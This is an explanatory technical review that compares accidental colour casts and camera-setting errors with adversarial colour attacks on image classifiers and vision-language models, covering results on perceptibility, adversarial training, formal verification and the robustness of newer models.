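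*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best networks had overtaken people on most of the tested sets of distorted or otherwise unusual images. People and networks still made mistakes on different images, so similar accuracy does not mean that they recognise objects in the same way.

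## How do accidental colour errors compare with adversarial perturbations?

A photograph with the wrong white balance can make a network fail in the same way as an adversarial perturbation, which is a change that someone has computed or searched for to make the network err. A camera sets its white balance without any information about the network, so the risk from accidental errors depends on how often the network fails across the settings that occur in practice. An attacker keeps searching until a change works, so a network is vulnerable if any permitted change makes it fail. The failure rate can be several times higher under attack, even with the same kinds of colour change.

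### Average error and worst-case error

An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Making a network label a car as a fish, for example, takes a targeted attack, which is usually harder than making it give the car any wrong label.

Researchers often limit the size of the change with a norm, a single number that measures a list of changes. If an attacker changes three pixel values by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the L∞ norm is 0.04 (the size of the largest change), the L2 norm is 0.05 (the square root of the sum of the squares) and the L0 norm is 2 (the number of values changed). A common limit is an L∞ norm of 8/255, or about 0.03, which allows each channel of each pixel to shift by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

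Accidents and attacks fit into one notation. Let F be the network, x a photograph and y its correct label, and let T_s(x) be the photograph after a change with setting s. The expression 1[A] equals 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, and E denotes an average. For a camera, s is a white-balance setting that occurs with probability P(s), and the expected error is

E_(x,y) E_(s∼P) 1[F(T_s(x)) ≠ y]

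An attacker can choose any s in a permitted set S, separately for each photograph, so the average over s becomes a maximum:

E_(x,y) max_(s∈S) 1[F(T_s(x)) ≠ y]

In a noise attack, which changes each pixel value separately, s is the list of changes, T_s(x) is x + s, and S contains every list whose norm is within the limit. For a targeted attack, "≠ y" becomes "= t", where t is the label the attacker wants.

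Suppose a camera has ten equally likely settings and the network misclassifies each photograph at exactly one of them. The expected error is 10%, but the worst-case error is 100%. ResNet-50 misclassified about 35% of Afifi and Brown's emulated ImageNet images. Based on that average alone, an attacker who could pick the worst of the ten versions of each photograph might cause an error rate anywhere from about 35% to 100%.

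Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, measured something close to both quantities. They shifted the hue of every pixel in an image by one random amount and the saturation by another, and repeated this until VGG-16 misclassified the image or 1,000 tries had run out. The first try changed only the hue, and the network misclassified just over 14% of CIFAR-10 images. By the end of the search, its accuracy had fallen from 93.6% to 5.7%. Stronger saturation changes explain part of the difference, because the permitted range grew with each try. But repetition alone has a large effect. If every image had an independent 14% chance of being misclassified on each try, the network would misclassify 78% of them within ten tries.

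Hosseini and Poovendran's formal condition for an adversarial example is that people still see the same object but the network classifies it differently. The condition doesn't require intent, so a badly white-balanced photograph of a cat that ResNet-50 labels "doormat" meets it. In this sense, a colour error acts like an untargeted attack.

Accidental colour errors differ from adversarial perturbations in how s is chosen. The probabilities P(s) of accidental errors depend on cameras, lights and photographers, and they stay the same if someone replaces the network, whereas an attacker chooses s according to F and can adapt to a new network. An accidental error is also not chosen to produce a particular label. If someone picks a white-balance setting or installs a coloured lamp to fool a network, the pictures may look exactly like accidental ones, but the relevant figure is the worst-case error.

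### Size and degrees of freedom

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and a noise attack can change each one separately. A colour cast has one degree of freedom if it depends only on colour temperature, or two if the red and blue gains vary independently. The emulator's matrix has 27 weights, but the photograph and the chosen setting determine all of them.

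The cast makes up for this by being larger than a typical noise attack. In the first-layer example, an orange cast turned a mid-grey into (0.6, 0.5, 0.35). Blue shifts by 0.15, or about 38/255, which is nearly five times the usual noise-attack limit of 8/255. If a whole 224 × 224 photograph were that grey, the L2 norm of the change would be 224 × √(0.1² + 0.15²), or about 40. A noise attack that changed every value by the full 8/255 would have an L2 norm of about 12.

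A simplified network shows why such a small change can do more damage than a larger colour shift. Its score is the sum of all 150,528 input values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, with random signs. A noise attacker raises each value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each value with a negative one by the same amount, which adds 0.031 × 0.001 × 150,528 = 4.7 to the score. A shift of 0.15 in every blue value affects 50,176 weights, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancel. The typical imbalance is √50,176 = 224 weights, so the score changes by only about 0.15 × 0.001 × 224 = 0.03. Real weights are not random, and a filter that detects red responds to a colour cast in the same direction everywhere on a grey surface, so casts do cause errors, though far fewer than noise attacks.

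### Attacks on colour

Several attacks that change only or mainly colours fall between accidental colour casts and noise attacks. Hosseini and Poovendran's is the simplest, with two parameters for the whole image. It keeps each pixel's value component, the largest of its three channels, fixed.

Unlike the hue shifts discussed earlier, this attack can tint greys, because it adds to the saturation instead of multiplying it. Software usually gives greys a hue of 0, so if the attack adds two-thirds to the hue and 0.3 to the saturation, a grey of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.35, 0.35, 0.5). The attack multiplies all greys by the same three factors, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, as a blue cast would. However, the same setting also turns a red apple blue, which no white-balance error would do.

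ReColorAdv, which Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, applies one rule to every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. The attacker sets the new colours at the points of a grid in colour space, and the method interpolates between them. One constraint limits how far any colour can move, and another encourages similar colours to move in similar directions. In the RGB version, each channel can change by up to 0.1, or about 25/255. Laidlaw and Feizi allow more than the usual 8/255 because people notice a uniform change less easily than separate changes to each pixel.

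Although ReColorAdv is a global perturbation, it has many degrees of freedom. Its RGB grid has 25 × 25 × 25 points with three values each, or 46,875 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image contains only 3,072. Most grid points lie far from any colour in a given image, and the constraints limit the others, but ReColorAdv can still treat pale yellow quite differently from dark blue, a freedom that a colour cast lacks.

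The cAdv attack in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) recolours a photograph using a network that adds colour to grey images. It keeps the photograph's original lightness and adjusts the colour hints that guide the network until the classifier gives the attacker's chosen wrong label.

In a less realistic variant, they adjusted the colouring network itself, and the resulting colours were often typical of the target class. A picture with a green tint all over was classified as "golf cart", a class whose photographs usually contain grass. A picture with a blue road was classified as "tench", a fish, although the car on the road was still clearly visible. These are selected examples, but they suggest how an accidental colour cast might cause a photograph to be mistaken for a class that often has that colour.

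The attack in *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) recolours a photograph region by region. A segmentation network first finds people, sky, vegetation and water. The attack leaves people unchanged and keeps the other three within natural-looking colour ranges, while everything else, such as walls and curtains, can take any colour. It tries random colour shifts of increasing strength and needs only the classifier's prediction, not its internal weights. White balance could not produce such images, because it applies the same gains to every region.

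| Attack | Held fixed | Network and images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | Value; same shifts for all pixels | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7% |
| ReColorAdv | Same rule for all pixels; limited change | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy fell from 92.2% to 3.0% |
| cAdv | Lightness | ResNet-50, ten ImageNet classes | Chosen wrong label in 99.8% of cases |
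| ColorFool | Lightness; colours of people | ResNet-50, 3,000 ImageNet images | Wrong label in 91.7% of cases |

The 3.0% accuracy is for a version of ReColorAdv that works in CIELUV, a colour space where distances roughly match perceived differences. The RGB version reduced accuracy to 5.9%. Converting the images to greyscale did not help, because the attack also changes brightness. When Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network on greyscale images, the attack reduced its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%.

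Degrees of freedom matter most in targeted attacks. Hosseini and Poovendran reached the chosen label for 35.4% of the CIFAR-10 images that VGG-16 had classified correctly. When Bhattad and colleagues tried the same two-number attack on ImageNet, it succeeded in only 1.2% of cases, while cAdv almost always succeeded. Changing two numbers can often make a network misclassify a photograph, but rarely as a particular class. An accidental cast also has only one or two numbers, and nobody chooses them to mislead the network, so it should mostly cause errors between classes that the network already treats as similar.

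### Spatial frequency and transfer between networks

Noise attacks mostly have a high spatial frequency, meaning they vary sharply from one pixel to the next. Colour attacks and casts vary slowly, if at all, within a surface. This affects which defences work. A median filter replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, so it largely removes small random variations on a grey wall. But if a cast has shifted the whole wall by 0.15, every neighbour has the same shift and the filter leaves it in place.

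Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues used this difference to detect attacks. They compared a classifier's predictions before and after filtering or compressing an image, and set the threshold to falsely flag 5% of clean images. Among scene photographs altered to fool ResNet-50, the combined filters detected between 81% and 99% of the images from four norm-limited attacks, but only about a quarter of those from colour attacks. The filters would probably be just as poor at detecting accidental colour casts.

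Colour attacks also transfer better: images made to fool one network more often fool another. In the same study, an iterative noise attack on ResNet-50 changed its label for 87.3% of the ImageNet images, but the same altered images changed AlexNet's label only 8.7% of the time. ColorFool images made for ResNet-50 fooled AlexNet 59.2% of the time. One explanation, from Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, is that noise attacks overfit to a particular network's weights. But AlexNet is also unusually sensitive to colour. It lost more than twice as much accuracy as ResNet when De and Pedersen removed colour. ColorFool images made for AlexNet fooled ResNet-50 only 11.4% of the time.

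In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared their own colour attack with several others on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. Their attack, also called Natural Color Fool, takes realistic colours for each type of region from other photographs and combines them into one target palette. It then moves the photograph's colours towards that palette in CIELAB colour space, using a single 3 × 3 matrix and a single shift. The table gives error rates for images made to fool ResNet-18. ViT-S and DeiT-S are transformers.

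| Change | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 7.5% | 13.3% | 5.8% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 93.4% | 37.0% | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6% | 38.1% | 21.4% | 17.3% |
| cAdv | 100.0% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 30.4% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 22.9% | 35.5% | 9.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9% | 66.7% | 53.0% | 32.8% |

The attack that transfers best is also among the closest in form to a colour cast, since it treats every pixel alike and has only about a dozen parameters. However, it makes very strong changes, which probably also help it transfer. DeiT-S resisted every attack better than ResNet-50. DeiT-S's error rate was only 3.4 points higher on ColorFool images than on unaltered ones, so an attack's high success rate against one network can be a poor predictor of its success against another.

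An adversarial perturbation computed to fool one network often transfers, meaning that it fools other networks too. An accidental colour cast isn't computed from any network, so the idea of transfer doesn't apply. The closest equivalent is that Afifi and Brown's images with emulated colour casts lowered the accuracy of all six ImageNet networks by similar amounts.

### Do people notice the changes?

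An attacker may need to avoid attention, and several of these attacks rely on people overlooking natural-looking colour changes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 346 participants who had passed a colour-vision test. Each participant rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Three of the six attacks changed colours, and the other three used image-generating diffusion models.

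| Attack | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Success against the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | 0.92 | 14.2% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 30.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 1.03 | 92.2% |

Fazlija and colleagues would have called an attack imperceptible if the two means differed by no more than 0.2. The smallest difference among the colour attacks was about 2. Even the least noticeable diffusion attack had a difference of 1.1, and it fooled the network on only 8.1% of the photographs.

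Bhattad and colleagues had found cAdv much harder to spot. They showed people an original and an altered photograph for three seconds and asked which was more realistic. People chose the altered one 43% to 48% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. The *SCOOTER* attacks had to fool a ResNet-50 already trained to resist noise attacks, which may have required stronger colours. *SCOOTER*'s participants had also seen examples of recoloured images, and they rated pictures one at a time, with no three-second limit. The studies suggest that people can miss these changes at a glance but usually notice them when they know what to look for.

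Neither study included accidental casts. A strong cast is easy to see, but viewers may notice that a photograph is too orange without suspecting that someone has altered it. Under the formal definition that Fazlija and colleagues propose, an unrestricted adversarial example must look about as unmodified as the original. A mislabelled photograph with a cast could meet or fail this requirement, depending on whether viewers attribute the tint to lamplight or to a filter.

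### Random and optimised lighting

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) directly compared random lighting changes with optimised ones in *When Lighting Deceives*. They tested vision-language models, which process images and text together, on 300 photographs from the COCO dataset. A diffusion model relit each photograph with three virtual lamps. The attack controlled each lamp's horizontal position, vertical position, intensity and radius, giving twelve numbers in total. An evolutionary search tried 20 settings at a time for up to 200 rounds, keeping those that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct label.

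| Model | Original lighting | Random lighting | Optimised lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |

Random lighting caused 36% to 62% of the loss seen under optimised lighting. Optimisation therefore made the loss much larger, but a large part of it occurred without an attacker. The images also reduced the accuracy of models that answer questions about pictures, although Liu and colleagues had optimised the lighting only against the CLIP image encoders. LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of the questions correctly with the original lighting, 50% with random lighting and 43% with optimised lighting. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* makes a similar comparison for models that control robots.

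The figures for random relighting probably overstate the effect of ordinary changes in lighting, because a diffusion model redraws the picture and can alter more than the light. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the images for naturalness out of 4, and it gave the original photographs 3.65, the randomly relit ones 2.2 to 2.6 and the optimised ones about 2.1. The attack did not control the colour of the lamps, so its results concern lighting in general more than white balance.

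### Does training against noise help with colour?

The standard defence against noise attacks is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Its protection against colour changes seems to depend mainly on how large they are. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The two versions of ReColorAdv are from Laidlaw and Feizi, and the hue and saturation shift is from Hosseini and Poovendran.

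| Colour attack | Limit on the change | Ordinary network | Noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv, RGB | About 25/255 per channel | 5.9% | 74.9% |
| ReColorAdv, CIELUV | Similar overall size | 3.0% | 50.6% |
| Hue and saturation shift | None on hue | 5.7% | 8.4% |

Noise training gave a lot of protection against ReColorAdv but almost none against the unlimited shift. TRADES, a variant of noise training, did better still against ReColorAdv, with 81.3% accuracy on the RGB version and 59.2% on the CIELUV version. Oddly, a network trained against ReColorAdv kept only 43.5% and 45.8%, respectively. But the TRADES network's accuracy fell to 5.7% when Laidlaw and Feizi combined ReColorAdv with noise and small movements of pixels.

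Other tests of larger changes agree with the last row of the table. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues combined noise training with a modified training objective for ResNet-110. This cut the success rate of an iterative noise attack from 96.9% to 50.0%, but ColorFool's stayed above 99%. Bhattad and colleagues used four variants of cAdv to make images that fooled ResNet-50, then tested those images on two versions of ResNet-152. Depending on the variant, the images fooled the ordinary version in 7% to 17% of cases and the noise-trained version in 10% to 19%.

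In *SCOOTER*, the hue and saturation shift had a success rate of only 14.2% against a noise-trained ResNet-50. This does not show that networks in general resist such shifts, because Fazlija and colleagues selected photographs that this network classified correctly and with high confidence, and they did not attack an ordinary network for comparison. Natural Color Fool defeated the noise-trained network on 92.2% of the same photographs.

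Noise training plausibly makes the network's answer stable for some distance around each training image in every direction, including the directions of colour changes. A mild cast might stay within that distance, while a blue shift of 38/255 could easily exceed it. None of these studies tested this directly by measuring a noise-trained network's average accuracy under accidental casts. Noise training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Laidlaw and Feizi's noise-trained network scored 84.8% on them, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary one.

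### Testing or proving every colour change

A program can search the whole range of a colour cast because the cast has so few degrees of freedom. The settings from 2850 K to 7500 K span 218 mireds, so testing a photograph at every mired takes 219 versions. Separate red and blue gains with 200 steps each give 40,000 versions, which is still feasible. A noise attack with only two options for each of 150,528 values has 2^150,528 combinations, a number with more than 45,000 digits.

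A dense search can still miss an error between two neighbouring settings. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with rotation, where being right at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees does not prove that a classifier is right at every angle in between. For a very simple colour cast on a finished photograph, a program could test every possible image. Pixel values are rounded to 256 levels per channel, so lowering the blue gain from 1 to 0.7 produces only about 10,000 distinct images. More complicated changes require formal verification, which proves that no setting in a range changes the label.

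In the cat example from the first-layer discussion, "tabby" led "lynx" by 0.4, and each unit of red signal reduced the lead by 3. Let s be the strength of the orange cast, from 0 to 1, so that a mid-grey becomes (0.5 + 0.1s, 0.5, 0.5 − 0.15s). The red filter then gives 0.175s, and the lead is 0.4 − 0.525s. The lead is positive for every s below 0.76, which proves that the label stays "tabby" for all those casts without testing any of them.

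A verifier designed for noise attacks would let each channel vary separately by up to ε. The filter's response could then reach 2ε, and the lead would be certain to stay positive only if ε were below 0.067. The cast changes blue by that much at s = 0.44. This proof therefore covers a much smaller range, because it has to allow for combinations of changes that no cast produces.

Mohapatra and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a layer in front of the network. Its input is the size of the colour change and its output is the altered image, so an existing verifier can work with one number instead of thousands. Because real networks are not linear, the verifier has to use upper and lower bounds on each layer's output. Splitting the range of colour changes into smaller parts makes these bounds tighter.

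For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, treating hue shifts as separate pixel changes gave proofs of robustness only up to 0.4 degrees on average. The extra layer raised this to 24 degrees, and splitting the range of shifts raised it to 108. A grid search found the first successful attack at 118 degrees on average, so the proofs covered most of the safe range. However, each proof ruled out only one randomly chosen wrong label, which is easier than ruling out all nine.

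Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, applied verification to a prototype network from Airbus that sorts 32 × 32 greyscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. They tried to prove that brightness changes or noise could not alter the network's answer on the 1,145 test images it classified correctly. The table covers the 1,097 images for which the analysis finished within its overall time limit.

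| Change | Proved safe | Error found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same brightness shift for all pixels, up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Separate change to each pixel, up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |

The verifier proved four times as many images safe against brightness shifts as against noise, even though the brightness shift could be ten times as large. Successful proofs took an average of 84 seconds for brightness at this limit and 315 seconds for noise. The verifier also proved 839 of 1,145 images safe against contrast changes of up to 50% in either direction. The brightness model is simpler than a real exposure error because it does not clip values that go below black or above white.

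Neither group verified a colour cast, but the same method should apply. With the blending formula from Afifi and Brown's later network, every pixel of a photograph changes linearly with the weight b, so a single added input could represent the whole range of colour temperatures. The main obstacle is the size of modern networks, since verification left 537 noise questions undecided even for the small runway classifier. Such a proof would also cover only the photographs checked, so it could not guarantee the right label for a new one.

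## Are newer and larger models still affected?

Newer and larger models probably lose less accuracy to colour errors than the networks of 2019 did. However, nobody seems to have published a repeat of Afifi and Brown's white-balance test on current vision transformers, CLIP-type models (which learn to match images with captions), promptable segmenters or multimodal assistants. The available evidence comes from tests of other colour and camera changes, in which the best recent models did much better than older ones but still made errors.

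The closest study to a repeat, *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models*, uses test scenes photographed with several real white-balance settings, but its networks estimate the lighting in a scene rather than recognise objects. *On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023) reports how Segment Anything, a network that outlines whatever object a user points to, performs under noise, blur and weather effects. In one test, the strongest Gaussian noise lowered the share of correctly labelled object pixels from 95.4% to 90.7%, but the effect of noise is a poor predictor of the effect of colour casts. Relighting misled CLIP models in Liu and colleagues' tests, but those tests did not control the colour of the lamps.

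### Random colour changes on 36 models

The broadest test of colour changes is in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, for which Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 image classifiers. The smallest training set had 1.2 million images and the largest about 22 billion. They altered ImageNet's validation images in four separate ways:

- rotating the hue by a random amount, up to half a turn in either direction
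- multiplying the saturation by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9
- changing the contrast by multiplying all pixel values by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9
- making the whole image lighter or darker by a random amount

Zimmerli and colleagues call these changes attacks, but they did not search for the most harmful setting, so their results are average errors of the kind that could occur by accident. The table gives the share of initially correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training.

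| Model | Parameters | Training images | Hue | Saturation | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 1.2 million | 14.6% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 151 million | 400 million | 27.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 20.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (DFN) | 428 million | 2 billion | 10.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 9.7% |
| SigLIP 2 SO400 | 1.1 billion | 22 billion | 6.3% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
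| SwinV2-L | 198 million | 14 million | 6.7% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 142 million | 7.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| DINOv2-G | 1.1 billion | 142 million | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.8% |

Hue shifts were the most harmful change for 27 of the 36 models. The share of correct answers lost to these shifts was only a seventh as large for DINOv2-G, a transformer trained mainly on unlabelled images, as for ResNet-50. But newer models don't always do better. OpenAI's small CLIP model lost nearly twice as large a share as ResNet-50, perhaps partly because it was not trained on ImageNet's classes and had to match each image to a phrase such as "a photo of a dog".

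All four changes leave greys neutral, unlike a colour cast. Casts did more harm than such changes in several earlier tests, so DINOv2-G could lose considerably more than 2% of its correct answers under a strong cast.

### Model size, data size and data quality

Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted formulas for how the error rate falls as models and datasets grow. Considered alone, ten times more training data went with an error rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times more parameters with one 13.4 points lower. But large models usually have large training sets, so the two effects overlap. A formula that includes both gives

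error rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

Under these formulas, the predicted error rate falls by less than half a point when a model of the same size is trained on ten times more data. However, the formulas average six kinds of change, including coloured shapes laid over the picture, new backgrounds and artistic drawings. The four colour and brightness tests make up only one of the six.

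Comparing closely related models gives a better idea of what matters for colour. The table shows pairs that differ mainly in one respect.

| What differs | Models | Errors under hue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | CLIP ViT-L/14, 400 million or 2.5 billion MetaCLIP images | 16.1% → 14.5% |
| Amount of data | CLIP ViT-B/32, about 400 million or 2 billion LAION images | 25.8% → 23.9% |
| Amount of data | BEiTv2-B, 1.2 million or 14 million images | 7.7% → 7.9% |
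| Selection of data | CLIP ViT-L/14, 2.5 billion MetaCLIP or 2 billion DFN images | 14.5% → 10.8% |
| Model size | CLIP on DFN images, 150 million or 428 million parameters | 16.0% → 10.8% |
| Model size | DINOv2, 23 million or 1.1 billion parameters | 7.0% → 2.1% |

Five or six times more data from the same source lowered the error rate by less than 2 points. DFN, a smaller collection filtered for quality, gave a larger improvement, and so did a larger model. Data quality and model size therefore seem to matter more for hue shifts than the amount of data. Differences in training, including any colour changes developers applied to the training images, may explain part of DINOv2's advantage, but the study did not isolate their effect.

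In a separate experiment, Zimmerli and colleagues trained three copies of ResNet-50 to ignore coloured polygons laid over images. The networks performed well when the polygons had new shapes or rotations but worse when they had new colours. This matches Geirhos and colleagues' finding that training on one kind of distortion may not help with another.

### Photographs taken with different camera settings

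Software changes like these may not resemble what a real camera does, so for *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-ES, a dataset of 202,000 photographs of ImageNet pictures shown on a screen in a dark room. For the test set, they photographed 1,000 pictures with two ceiling lamps on and off, using automatic exposure and 27 combinations of ISO (the sensor's sensitivity), shutter speed and aperture (the size of the lens opening).

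ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly. With the lamps on, it classified 79.0% correctly at the best camera settings, 4.5% at the worst and 34.4% with automatic exposure. Turning the lamps off changed its accuracy with automatic exposure by only 4.4 points, so the camera settings mattered far more than the lamps.

These results concern exposure and lighting. Baek and colleagues did not vary white balance. They also used a very wide range of exposure settings. The slowest shutter speed lets in 250 times as much light as the fastest, the highest ISO is 64 times the lowest, and the widest aperture admits about ten times as much light as the narrowest. The brightest combination is therefore about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, so some photographs must be almost black or almost white, and these have lost more information than any white-balance error would remove.

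A screen also gives off its own light, which limits the effect of the lamps. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore made ImageNet-ES Diverse for *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. It contains 192,000 photographs of objects that give off no light, presumably prints of the ImageNet pictures, taken under six combinations of left and right lamp brightness. The table gives accuracy in per cent on both datasets. "Average" is the mean over the 27 manual settings, and Lens is a method for choosing among them.

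| Network | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, average | Screen, Lens | Diverse, automatic | Diverse, average | Diverse, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 78.6 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 43.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2 | 51.8 | 58.3 | 81.2 | 21.8 | 14.0 | 45.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 85.3 | 30.8 | 18.5 | 55.3 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 93.0 | 45.5 | 29.3 | 74.4 |
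| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 93.1 | 62.8 | 35.3 | 82.9 |

The large recent models again did best. On the screen images with automatic exposure, DINOv2-g lost 10 points, while ResNet-50 lost 54. But DINOv2-g still lost 32 points on the Diverse images, so neither its size nor its carefully selected training data made it immune to bad photographs.

The smaller networks did worse on the screen images with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting. Baek and colleagues conclude that camera makers design automatic exposure for human viewers, whose needs differ from a network's. A bright screen in a dark room is also difficult for a light meter, which may explain why automatic exposure did worse than the average setting on these images but better on the Diverse images.

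### Letting the network choose the setting

Lens takes several photographs of the same scene and keeps the one about which the network is most confident. The confidence is the highest probability that the network gives to any class:

chosen setting = arg max over settings p of [ max over classes c of P(c | x_p) ]

Here x_p is the photograph taken with setting p. Suppose a network labels three photographs of a cat "tabby" with probability 0.45, "tabby" with 0.81 and "lynx" with 0.60. Lens keeps the second photograph and outputs "tabby". If the probability of "lynx" had been 0.90, Lens would have output the wrong label, so the method depends on the network assigning lower probabilities to wrong labels.

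Across 12 models, Lens raised average accuracy from 59.8% with automatic exposure to 85.6% on the screen images, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on the Diverse ones. Some of the photographs it chose looked too dark or too bright to a person. Always choosing the best photograph of each picture would have given 95.4% on the screen images, more than the 90.7% on the originals. With 27 attempts at each picture, at least one is likely to be classified correctly, just as an attacker with many attempts is likely to find one that causes an error.

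Baek and colleagues argue that the best setting depends on both the network and the scene. On the screen images, Lens beat the 73.4% average of a single setting chosen for all models and both datasets. But the 2024 study also found the best setting for each network, and with those settings ResNet-50 scored 80.1% and DINOv2-g 94.2%, slightly more than with Lens. Much of the gain may therefore come from avoiding bad settings rather than from adapting to each scene. Lens still has a practical advantage because it needs no labelled photographs to find a good setting.

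Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, which is too long for a moving scene. Using only the 18 fastest settings reduces this to 0.16 seconds. ResNet-18's accuracy then barely changed on the screen images (73.8% to 73.7%) but fell from 34.6% to 25.1% on the Diverse images, where fast shutter speeds often left too little light.

Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to CLIP in *Measurement Plasticity*. Their method selects not one photograph but the several whose internal features are statistically closest to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It makes altered copies of each photograph, discards the least certain predictions and takes a majority vote among the rest.

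| Method with CLIP ViT-B/16 | Screen images | Diverse images |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 49.0% | 37.7% |
| Best software adaptation, automatic exposure | 58.2% | 41.7% |
| Lens | 82.5% | 61.1% |
| Im and colleagues' method | 87.9% | 67.3% |

Im and colleagues also added digital changes of hue, saturation and brightness to seven software methods that adapt to photographs taken with automatic exposure. Accuracy on the screen images fell in every case, by between 0.3 and 8.1 points. Digital changes cannot recover detail that the sensor failed to record. But a raw image normally keeps enough information to apply different white-balance gains later, so a version of Lens for white balance could compare many settings from a single photograph, although neither group tested this.

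### Recoloured images and multimodal assistants

*ColorBench*, by Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), tests whether vision-language models still answer correctly when colours change. It has 493 original images, each with a question whose answer doesn't depend on colour. Liang and colleagues made nine variants of each image by rotating the hue of the whole picture, the object in question or the largest unrelated region by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Only three of the variants change the whole image, and even those leave greys neutral.

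The scores below are from a robustness test in which a model gets credit for an image only if it answers correctly for the original and all nine variants.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 38.7% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 52.3% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 69.9% |
| Gemini-2-flash | 70.7% |
| Gemini-2-flash, reasoning step by step | 73.6% |

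This is a worst-case score over ten versions of each image. A model fails an image if it gets any version wrong, so the score can exaggerate how often the model is wrong. GPT-4o failed on 53.8% of the images. If it got only one version of each of these wrong, it answered 94.6% of all the questions correctly. If it got all ten wrong, including the original, it answered only 46.2% correctly and the recolouring made no difference. Both cases give the same score, so the score does not measure the accuracy lost to colour.

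Step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-4o's results on the same images, which suggests that colour perception was not its only problem. Reasoning may have made its answers more consistent in general. Larger models also tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between size and score across the models whose size is public. There were exceptions, such as the 76-billion-parameter version of InternVL2, which scored 68.6%, ten points below the 40-billion one.

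### Naming the true colour under tinted light

Answering correctly when an image's colours change is a different ability from naming an object's true colour under tinted light. A model might correctly count three white cups under an orange lamp but call them orange. Answering correctly despite colour changes matters more for the misclassifications in Afifi and Brown's study, while naming the true colour is closer to colour constancy.

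In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether 155 models could recognise that an object's colour, size or shape stays the same when viewing conditions change. Most of the questions used photographs and videos. (The paper gives the number of experiments as both 236 and 253.) A typical colour problem is to recognise that a white wall is still white when the light makes it look different. With outliers removed, the models averaged 58.8% on colour, 58.4% on size and 72.3% on shape.

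Models with ten times as many parameters had colour scores about 10 points higher on average. But size explained only about 10% of the variation between models, so two models of the same size could differ greatly. The relationship was weaker than in *ColorBench*, although the two studies used different models and measures.

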